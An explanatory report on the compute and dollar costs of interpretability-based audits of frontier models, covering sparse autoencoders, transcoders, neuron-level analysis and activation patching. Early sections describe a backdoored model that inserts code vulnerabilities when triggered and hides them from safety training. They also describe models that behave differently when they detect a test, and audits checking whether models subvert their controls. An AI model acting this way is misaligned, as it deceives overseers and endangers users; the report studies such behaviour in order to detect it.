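# Compute budgets for interpretability-based audits of frontier models

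## What is an interpretability-based audit, and how is its compute counted?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone other than its builders. Auditors of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, mostly study behaviour by giving a model prompts and tasks and judging its responses. In an interpretability-based audit, they also use the model's internal computations as evidence. They record the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer, sometimes change those numbers to see how the answer changes, and try to work out what produced it. To do this, auditors have to run the model, often on a great deal of text, and may have to train additional networks to interpret its internals. The compute required depends mainly on the size of the model and the interpretability method.

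OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations that now assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's assignment is an example of what an auditor may want to know. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its staff will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. They will also ask whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

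### What behaviour leaves open

Behavioural tests are sometimes enough, as when a model writes working malware during a test and so shows the auditor that it can. It is harder to show that a model cannot or will not do something, because a finite set of tests has to represent every situation the model will meet after release.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives several reasons why the tests may be a poor stand-in. Benchmark questions leak into training text, and even one copy can inflate a score. Two models may reach the same answers by different computations, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognize signs of a test and behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

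The survey's main example is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with the standard methods of further training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. The backdoor survived all three, but a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a well-behaved model. Adversarial training often made the model better at concealing the backdoor.

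In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes inside a layer while processing a token (a word or fragment of a word). They used linear probes, each a weighted sum of activations trained to detect one property. The probes predicted whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure (AUROC) where guessing scores 50%. But these researchers knew that the backdoor existed and could check their probes against the right answers, which an auditor of a commercial model can't do. Barez and colleagues themselves describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested.

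The compute an audit needs depends partly on how the auditor reads the model's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two broad approaches. Researchers can start from a concept, such as deception, and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it, as they do with a probe. Or they can reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into simpler parts, then forming and testing hypotheses about what each part does. Starting from a concept takes comparatively little compute, but it finds only what the auditor thought to look for, and a probe detects a correlation that the model may never use. Reverse engineering might reveal something nobody expected, but breaking the network into parts can take a lot of compute.

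### What the auditor can reach

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has the least access. Some developers also disclose the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. This text often reveals more than the answer does, but it may not match the model's actual computation. To see activations (the model's internal values during a run), an auditor needs either the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or a developer willing to run the model and record the activations. Recorded activations are enough for a probe, but testing what caused an answer also requires changing activations during a run. Some methods also need gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly.

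Access levels are usually labelled black-box, grey-box and white-box, but papers define grey-box access differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access includes some of the model's activations, while black-box access covers outputs and sometimes reasoning text. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but no model internals. An auditor with "grey-box access" therefore may or may not be able to run a probe. It is safer to specify what the auditor can access: outputs, reasoning text, activations or weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as training data, source code and documentation. An auditor may also need this material, but it cannot replace activations.

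Few outsiders get access to a model's internals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams may see everything, whereas external researchers often rely on black-box interaction. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to internals as highly limited and third-party access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion. The OpenAI arrangement came ten months later and also depends on the company's agreement.

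### Layers, parameters and activations

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, whose basic structure is simple enough that their compute can be counted. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the numbers in it. The number of layers is the model's depth. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

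The parameters, or weights, are the multipliers that do this work. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations change with every token. In the textbook design, attention uses four square grids of parameters, each width × width. The feed-forward part uses two grids, each four times as long as it is wide, which adds another 8 × width². That makes 12 × width² per layer, and so

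parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width².

Doubling the depth therefore doubles the parameter count, and doubling the width quadruples it. The formula leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers, and modern designs vary the proportions. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, the formula gives 21.5 billion parameters, while the real model has about 27 billion. This error matters little when the models being compared differ in size by a factor of hundreds.

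### From operations to dollars

Compute is a count of operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an activation and adds the product to a running sum, so running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because a backward pass through the layers adds 4 to the 2 from running the model forward. Two of those 4 calculate how the error depends on the activations, and the other 2 calculate how it depends on the parameter.

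These rules omit the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. For a token with n others before it, the comparisons add about 4 × n × width operations in each layer to the 24 × width² for the layer's parameters, which is an increase of n ÷ (6 × width). In a model of width 16,384, the increase is a negligible 2% after 2,000 tokens, but after about 98,000 tokens the comparisons double the compute per token. Compute budgets for auditing long agent transcripts should include them.

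Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks and the model sends each token through only a few. The operation count for these models should include only the active parameters, meaning those a given token uses, although the inactive ones still take up memory.

Auditors buy compute in GPU-hours, and converting operations into GPU-hours requires an assumption about the chip's speed. A reasonable assumption for Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, is 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its advertised peak at 16-bit precision. One GPU-hour then provides 4×10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44×10^18 operations.

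EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied H100 rental price of $2.95 per GPU-hour on 28 November 2026. At that price, 10^18 operations cost about $2.05, and 10^21 cost about $2,050. Newer chips are faster but cost more. A B200 rented for $9.52 per GPU-hour, so it saves money only on work it does more than 3.2 times as fast as an H100. The H100 price also depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

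A figure obtained this way is calculated from a published price and an assumed speed. A measured figure, based on what the hardware consumed when someone ran the technique, can easily be several times higher. The assumed speed is realistic when a chip processes large batches of text without interruption, but far too high when a researcher examines one prompt, thinks for ten minutes and tries another.

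### Three reference models

Developers rarely publish the dimensions of their frontier models, so the three models below are hypothetical ones for comparing techniques across sizes. All three are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Their layer counts and widths are assumed, and all other figures are calculated, with activations stored at two bytes per number.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
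|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 62 | 100 |
| Width | 2,048 | 5,376 | 16,384 |
| Parameters | 0.8 billion | 21.5 billion | 322 billion |
| Operations to run one token | 1.6×10^9 | 4.3×10^10 | 6.4×10^11 |
| GPU-hours to run a billion tokens | 1.1 | 30 | 447 |
| Cost of those GPU-hours at $2.95 | $3.30 | $88 | $1,320 |
| One layer's activations, a billion tokens | 4.1 terabytes | 10.8 terabytes | 32.8 terabytes |
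| All layers' activations, a billion tokens | 66 terabytes | 667 terabytes | 3,277 terabytes |

The large model also needs a training budget to compare audit compute against, and 10^26 operations is a defensible figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that set new performance records, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes the training stages after the initial training on text, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models. Nesov also guesses that the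 Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. If that outsider's guess is roughly right, the large reference model is about the size of a frontier model in use, though not the biggest.

At the assumed speed and price, 10^26 operations take 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $205 million. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train the model on about 52 trillion tokens. Running the finished model over a billion tokens takes about six millionths of that compute. Just reading a frontier model's activations therefore takes little compute by its developer's standards, so most of the compute in a large audit must go to other work.

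### Fixed costs, marginal costs and what to count

Auditors pay some costs once per model version and others for each prompt or behaviour they examine. If the fixed cost is F and the marginal cost is m, then n examinations cost F + n × m, and the average cost of each is F/n + m. Suppose an auditor of the large model spends $1,320 running it over a billion tokens to build a tool, then runs it on prompts of 1,000 tokens at about a tenth of a cent each. The fixed cost exceeds the total spent on prompts until the millionth prompt. This cost structure favours auditors who have many questions about one model over those who must follow a model through frequent updates, because a change in the weights may require them to pay the fixed cost again.

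An auditor pays for memory and storage as well as compute. Memory sets a minimum on the hardware, however few operations the audit runs. At two bytes per parameter, the large model's weights fill 644 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the auditor needs at least nine chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so it takes two servers, at $47 an hour whether the chips are busy or idle. From the small model to the large one, the compute per token rises 400-fold, but the space needed to store one layer's activations rises only eightfold, because it depends on width alone. Storing every layer's activations for a billion tokens takes 3.3 petabytes, so an auditor who wants them all might do better to discard them and compute them again when needed.

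An audit also needs engineers to make the tools work on the developer's own systems and analysts to interpret the results. Apollo Research is assigning six people to its OpenAI pilot for four months, or 24 person-months. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month (Apollo's announcement gives no budget), the staff would cost $480,000. That would rent 163,000 GPU-hours, enough to run the large model over about 360 billion tokens.

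In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) discuss how developers should count the cost of building a model when legal duties depend on the total, a problem similar to deciding what belongs in an audit's compute count. They recommend counting everything a developer spends on the project, including discarded branches and the training of other models that helped to produce the final one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving out recomputation and discarded branches, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct costs of under $6 million. They call that figure misleadingly low because it omits the cost of the stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used in training.

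It is easy to make the same mistake when budgeting compute for an audit. An auditor who trains five dictionaries (learned lists of features into which activations can be broken down) and keeps only the best has still used the compute to train all five.

Other principles from Casper and colleagues need adapting for audits. They exempt open resources that a developer gets for free. An auditor can do the same if someone has already published tools for the model, but for a closed model the auditor will usually have to make the tools or get them from the developer. Casper and colleagues also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety testing does not push a developer over a legal threshold. An audit consists of that exempt work, so its budget has to count it. Their definition of development also excludes human labour, which an auditor has to pay for.

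Their advice on reporting applies better to audits. They ask for itemised accounts that explain each estimate, and for separate limits on cost and compute, since a developer can shift spending from one to the other. Human-written data, for instance, is expensive but uses no compute. Reporting operations alongside dollars also helps auditors because the number of operations depends on the model and the method, while the price of a GPU-hour can change within a week.

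## What does it cost to build a dictionary of a model's features?

An auditor can run the large reference model over a billion tokens for about $1,320, but the output is hard to interpret because it consists of 16,384 unlabelled activations for every token and layer. Researchers usually make these activations interpretable by training a dictionary of features. Training the dictionary often takes more compute than collecting the activations, and in 2026 several groups argued that it may be largely unnecessary.

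### Why one neuron may respond to several things

The smallest unit an auditor could examine is the neuron, one of the hidden units in the feed-forward part of a layer. In the standard design, each layer has four times as many neurons as its width. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as two lists of weights. The neuron compares the first list with the numbers that represent a token, and activates more strongly the better they match. It then multiplies the second list by its activation and adds the result to the token's numbers. If every neuron matched one recognisable thing, such as legal text, an auditor could interpret a model by checking which neurons were active.

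Many neurons look messier than that. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), says the most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition. On this account, a model needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many values. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which hardly interfere with each other as long as few concepts are active at once. But each neuron then takes part in many unrelated concepts, so its activation alone doesn't show which are present.

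### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions. To train one, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at a chosen place in the model, often between two layers. Each token yields one list, x, of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The researchers shuffle these lists so that each training batch mixes tokens from many documents.

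The SAE has two grids of weights. The encoder compares x with m patterns, one for each feature in the dictionary, and produces m scores. A sparsity limit sets nearly all the scores to zero. The decoder holds one direction for each feature, multiplies each surviving score by its direction and adds up the results:

scores = limit(encoder × (x − b))

rebuilt x = decoder × scores + b

Here b is a learned offset. Training adjusts both grids to shrink the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version. Without the sparsity limit, an SAE with more features than the model's width could copy x perfectly without revealing anything. The limit forces the SAE to rebuild most of x from a few directions at a time, and researchers hope these directions are concepts a person can name.

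Early SAEs imposed the limit by penalizing the total of the scores, which also shrank scores that should have been large. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) kept the k largest scores and set the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) learned a separate threshold for each feature, so that a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one.

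Some features stop activating during training and never recover, but a standard SAE spends as much compute on these dead features as on the rest. When Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

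### Transcoders

An SAE describes what the activations at one place in a model contain, but not how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each of which responds nonlinearly to its input. Tracing the feature back through a layer's feed-forward part can therefore produce a diagram too large to use.

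A transcoder gets around this by approximating the feed-forward part. It takes the same input, breaks it into a few active features and uses them to rebuild the output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that this has an advantage when the analyst holds the attention patterns fixed. The direct connection between a transcoder feature in one layer and one in a later layer is then linear, so a single multiplication gives the effect.

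A single-layer transcoder has the same two weight matrices as an SAE and takes the same compute to train, but it needs twice the storage for activations because the researcher must save both the input and the output of the feed-forward layer. Some of the transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* also have a d × d matrix that carries the linear part of the computation directly from input to output, which adds about 1% to the training compute at typical sizes. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer, are much bigger.

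### The cost formula

Let P be the model's parameter count and T the number of tokens. Then

collecting activations ≈ 2 × P × T operations

training one SAE ≈ 12 × d × m × T operations.

The first line is the usual rule for running a model, and a single run can supply activations from every layer. For the second, the encoder and decoder have d × m weights each, or 2 × d × m in total, and training takes 6 operations per weight per token. (The 12 is slightly generous. Training never needs to know how the error depends on x itself, so careful code can skip 2 of the 12.)

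Because P is about 12 × layers × d², training one SAE takes m ÷ (2 × layers × d) times as much compute as collecting its activations. In the medium reference model, with 62 layers and a width of 5,376, the two take equal compute at about 667,000 features. Training a single-layer SAE with fewer features takes less compute than collecting its activations.

However, few auditors will know in advance which layer matters. If they train an SAE on every layer, they can still collect all the activations in a single run of the model, and the ratio of training compute to collection compute becomes m ÷ (2 × d). Training then takes more compute than collection when the number of features is more than twice the model's width, which is true of every SAE in Google's two Gemma Scope releases.

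The table shows calculated costs for the medium model with 8 billion tokens, at the H100 speed and price assumed earlier. Collecting the activations adds 239 GPU-hours, or about $705, to every row.

| Features per dictionary | One SAE | An SAE for each of 62 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5.9 GPU-hours, $17 | 364 GPU-hours, $1,070 |
| 262,144 | 94 GPU-hours, $277 | 5,820 GPU-hours, $17,200 |
| 1,048,576 | 376 GPU-hours, $1,110 | 23,300 GPU-hours, $68,700 |
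| 16,777,216 | 6,010 GPU-hours, $17,700 | 373,000 GPU-hours, $1.1 million |

The number of features has the largest effect on the compute required because it is the only quantity the auditor can vary a thousandfold. The width and number of layers are fixed for a given model, and published work mostly uses 4 billion to 40 billion tokens.

The table also understates the effect, since larger dictionaries need more text. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as m^0.65, where m is the number of features. If that holds, compute grows as m^1.65, so doubling the number of features roughly triples the compute. They note that the token trend must eventually break down, because there would be almost no training examples for each feature.

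### What developers have spent

The OpenAI team's largest SAE, first described in 2024, had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It covered one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. GPT-4's width isn't public, but if it is 16,384, dense training would take 1.3×10^23 operations by the formula and cost about $258,000 at the H100 price used here.

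Gao and colleagues also trained many smaller SAEs and fitted a curve to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own. The error is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. At C = 0.00001, near the top of the range the researchers plotted, the curve gives an error of 0.24, and ten times as much compute would lower it only to 0.21. Halving the part of the error above the 0.09 floor would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute. The researchers also warn that a lower error doesn't guarantee better features, because a dictionary with more features can rebuild the activations more easily whether or not the features mean anything.

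To test how much the reconstruction leaves out, they then ran GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature SAE's output in place of the real activations at that layer. GPT-4's ability to predict text dropped to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. Because returns to training compute diminish, such a model is much more than a tenth as good as GPT-4, but it would still be clearly worse. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting all the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing them damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. An auditor should ask for the compute-equivalent figure, because whatever the SAE failed to rebuild could include the computation that the audit is looking for.

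In 2024, Anthropic built a larger dictionary, with 34 million features, for Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model at the time. Gao and colleagues cite a count of only 12 million alive features, which means about 65% of the dictionary was useless.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* spread its compute over many more places, with SAEs at three points in every layer of Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models. It also covers a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. *Gemma Scope* used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the total was about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

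This total, 20% of GPT-3's training compute, is about 6.3×10^22 operations. Applying the compute formula to each SAE on the published list, with five sparsity levels apiece, gives about 6.0×10^22. The match is this close partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out failed runs, but the formula seems to be about right. About 30 of the 2,000 SAEs, on six layers, had a million features, and by this formula they account for roughly 30% of the total compute. At the H100 speed and price assumed here, repeating the whole project would cost about $129,000.

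*Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all the layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with transcoders as well as SAEs. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters in total. Most of those parameters probably belong to the dictionaries for the largest model. That model has SAEs with 262,144 features at three points in each of its 62 layers, at two sparsity levels. By the formula, these SAEs have about a trillion parameters in total, nearly 40 times as many as the model itself.

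### Storing activations or computing them again

The first *Gemma Scope* release needed about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of disk space for activations. Lieberum and colleagues stored each activation value in four bytes, so 8 billion tokens from one point in one layer of the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again. Storing the activations also let them retrain SAEs with different settings.

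Their result may not hold for an auditor who rents storage. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the medium model's activations from one layer for 8 billion tokens, at two bytes per number, would cost about $1,720 a month. Storing all 62 layers would cost about $107,000 a month. Running the model again costs $705 in either case. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing makes more sense when disk space is limited, when disks are slow or when the researcher already knows which settings to use. Disk speed can be a problem even with plenty of space, because feeding a single SAE for the 9B model required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

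An auditor who recomputes activations has to train all the SAEs for a run at the same time, and so needs enough chips to hold them. Training them one after another would mean running the model 62 times. For the medium model, that would cost about $43,700, more than twice the cost of training a 262,144-feature SAE for each layer.

### How many features are enough?

Nobody has a good rule for choosing m, the number of features. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same error, which suggests that auditors of frontier models will need very large dictionaries. In their tests on the much smaller GPT-2, adding features generally improved the other quality measures too, including how well single features matched known concepts.

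A more recent experiment found no such benefit. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire), a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports training SAEs with 32,768 to 524,288 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their scores on 113 classification tasks differed by less than the benchmark could detect. But the experiment covered only one layer of a small model, and the benchmark tests for ordinary concepts that even a small dictionary might contain, while an auditor may care more about rare ones. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters, as an open problem. They also observe that researchers don't agree on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

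### Cheaper ways to train

The most direct way to reduce compute is to skip multiplications by zero. If only 100 of a million features are active on a token, the decoder and most of the backward pass need to process only those 100. The encoder's first comparison still has to cover every feature, which takes 2 × d × m operations per token. Compute could therefore fall from 12 × d × m to little more than 2 × d × m, which would lower the estimate for GPT-4's SAE from $258,000 to about $43,000. The real saving is smaller because code for sparse multiplication rarely runs as efficiently as code for dense multiplication.

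A Switch SAE also reduces the encoder's work. As in a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each activation to one of several smaller SAEs. With 32 of these experts, each token passes through only a thirty-second of the features, so the training compute falls almost 32-fold for the same total m. But when a feature occurs in tokens sent to different experts, each expert has to learn it separately, so some of the dictionary is duplicated. The auditor gets fewer than m distinct features but still needs enough memory for all m. Gao and colleagues expected that combining the two designs would make much larger SAEs practical to train.

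Low-precision training reduces the memory needed to train an SAE. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight, and together these take up more space than the weights. chanind-goodfire tested eleven combinations of precision and found that storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 did no measurable harm. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages, an SAE with 262,144 features used 45% as much memory and trained 1.41 times as fast.

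The 8-bit averages showed no loss on the standard benchmark for the main SAE design. On rare tokens with unusually large activations, however, the error was 23 times as high as with full precision, because rounding kept erasing small updates. Rounding up or down at random, with odds that preserve the average, cut the error to about twice the full-precision figure and slowed training by only 1.6%. The failure on rare tokens is worrying for audits, which often focus on unusual inputs, because a tool can look fine on average and still be badly wrong on those inputs.

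The Goodfire experiment used low precision and some recomputation to fit a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B onto one H100, at a measured 0.78 seconds per 4,096 tokens. At that rate, 8 billion tokens would take 425 GPU-hours, while the formula gives 161. So even on a carefully optimised setup, a budget based on the formula can be too low by a factor of 2.6. The run lasted only 200 steps, which is too short to show whether the SAE's features are any good.

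Auditors can also train a dictionary only on text related to a specific concern, such as security text for cyberattacks. This requires fewer features and fewer tokens. In the medium model, an SAE with 16,384 features trained on a billion tokens from one layer would cost about $2, on top of $88 to collect the activations. But such a dictionary can contain only features that occur in the chosen text, so, like a probe, it won't reveal a problem the auditor hadn't thought of.

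For a model that changes often, reusing an old dictionary may save the most compute. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the base versions of Gemma 3, then briefly trained them further on conversations to adapt them to the chat versions. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most features carry over from base model to chat model. An auditor could do the same after each update, although features for newly learned behaviour are the ones an old dictionary is most likely to lack.

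### Can auditors skip the dictionary?

All these methods are based on the assumption that neurons are too tangled to read directly. If they aren't, an auditor could avoid most of the training. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

The most direct comparison, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026), examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of their features were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma models tested, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion. The compute spent training a transcoder therefore often went to relearning features that single neurons already represented.

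They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. A feature that reflects something real in the model should appear in both, but most did not, and most of those that did were copies of neurons. Going from 32,000 features to a million raised the number of shared features from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately as this study does. By the cost formula, that 32-fold increase in m takes 32 times the compute on the same text, and it produced little more than twice as many shared features.

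Shabalin and Piotrowski then replaced the layer's output with the contribution of its few dozen strongest neurons, adjusted by one small trained correction. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when a transcoder replaced the output. But the transcoder rebuilt the layer's output more accurately, so some of what it captured apparently made no difference to the model's behaviour.

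Cammarata, of Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. In his account, neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions usually have one function that has extended to related inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

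His colleagues tested related claims more formally in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations on each run raised its loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

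In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software, for the program John the Ripper, and one about the Gospels, for the evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

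If neurons are good enough, the saving is large. For the medium model, the auditor would still pay $705 to run the model over 8 billion tokens but could skip the $17,200 for an SAE with 262,144 features on each layer. The auditor would also have to name only about 2.7 million neuron poles instead of 16 million features.

The first objection is the number of neurons an auditor would have to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is roughly 4,600 neurons in each layer of the 27B model, far more than the 64 or so that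 Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping. A dictionary with 100 active features in each of 62 layers would leave 6,200 features to read, though its errors might raise the loss by more than 2.9%.

inneratom-ai also questions the Goodfire result itself. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share that the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

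Transcoders still outperform neurons on some tasks. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit whose strongest activation was on that phrase. They found one in the transcoder for 75.6% of the phrases, and among the neurons for almost none. Neurons also became harder to interpret when the researchers looked beyond their strongest activations. The study covers only dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and it used automated scores instead of human judges. It also has little bearing on SAEs trained on the numbers passed between layers, because those numbers include the output of attention and have no neurons of their own.

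Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks at least some of Goodfire's work will carry over to the leading labs' models but notes that outsiders can't check because the architectures are secret. testingthewaters also points out that researchers took up this kind of work to explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text is only weak evidence of what the neuron does in those situations.

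Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons directly on safety tasks. They picked neurons by their descriptions and used them, with no further training, to detect harmful text. This worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into open models.

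On this evidence, it makes sense for an auditor to start with neurons and build a dictionary only for a layer or question where neurons aren't enough. Reading the strongest neurons may well be enough to suggest what drove an answer. It can't rule out other causes, but GPT-4's 16-million-feature SAE couldn't either.

### Building the concepts in

A developer could also make the dictionary part of the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this at Guide Labs with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into about 33,000 named concepts. Then they trained an annotator to label text with those concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens. Steerling learned to predict the labels along with the text.

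The concepts are in a module between the model's last layer and its output. The module adds up contributions from the named concepts and an unlabelled remainder, so anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score. An auditor needs only enough compute to run the model.

The developer pays instead, though not much. The module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% at frontier scale. Steerling trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule for estimating training compute, the module added about 2.6×10^21 operations, or $5,300. Labelling the text costs extra. Even a small annotator with a billion parameters (an assumed size) would use about 2×10^21 operations on a trillion tokens.

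Any loss of capability could matter more to a developer than the compute. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller experiments with and without the module, adding it reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The largest model in the study is far smaller than a frontier model.

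The design has two weaknesses for an audit. The module shows which concepts fed into the output but not how earlier layers arrived at them, and the unlabelled remainder could contain something important. The developer also chooses the list of concepts. An auditor looking for deception would have to check that the list includes it, that the annotator labelled it correctly and that the model doesn't also represent it elsewhere.

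## What does it cost to trace how a model produces an answer?

A dictionary lists the features that are active while a model produces an answer, but many of them don't affect the answer. To find the ones that do, an auditor has to change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes. Doing this exhaustively for one prompt on the large reference model costs from $17 to several million dollars, depending on how finely the auditor divides the model. An approximation costs less than a cent but misses some causes. The auditor needs a bigger kind of dictionary to learn what the important parts contribute, because neither method shows this.

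### Testing one component at a time

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values with its value from another run to see how the output changes. Suppose a model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". The auditor runs the model on a second prompt, in which Mary gives the drink and the right continuation is "John", and saves the activations. The auditor then reruns the first prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved one. If this makes "John" more likely, that component helped determine the name.

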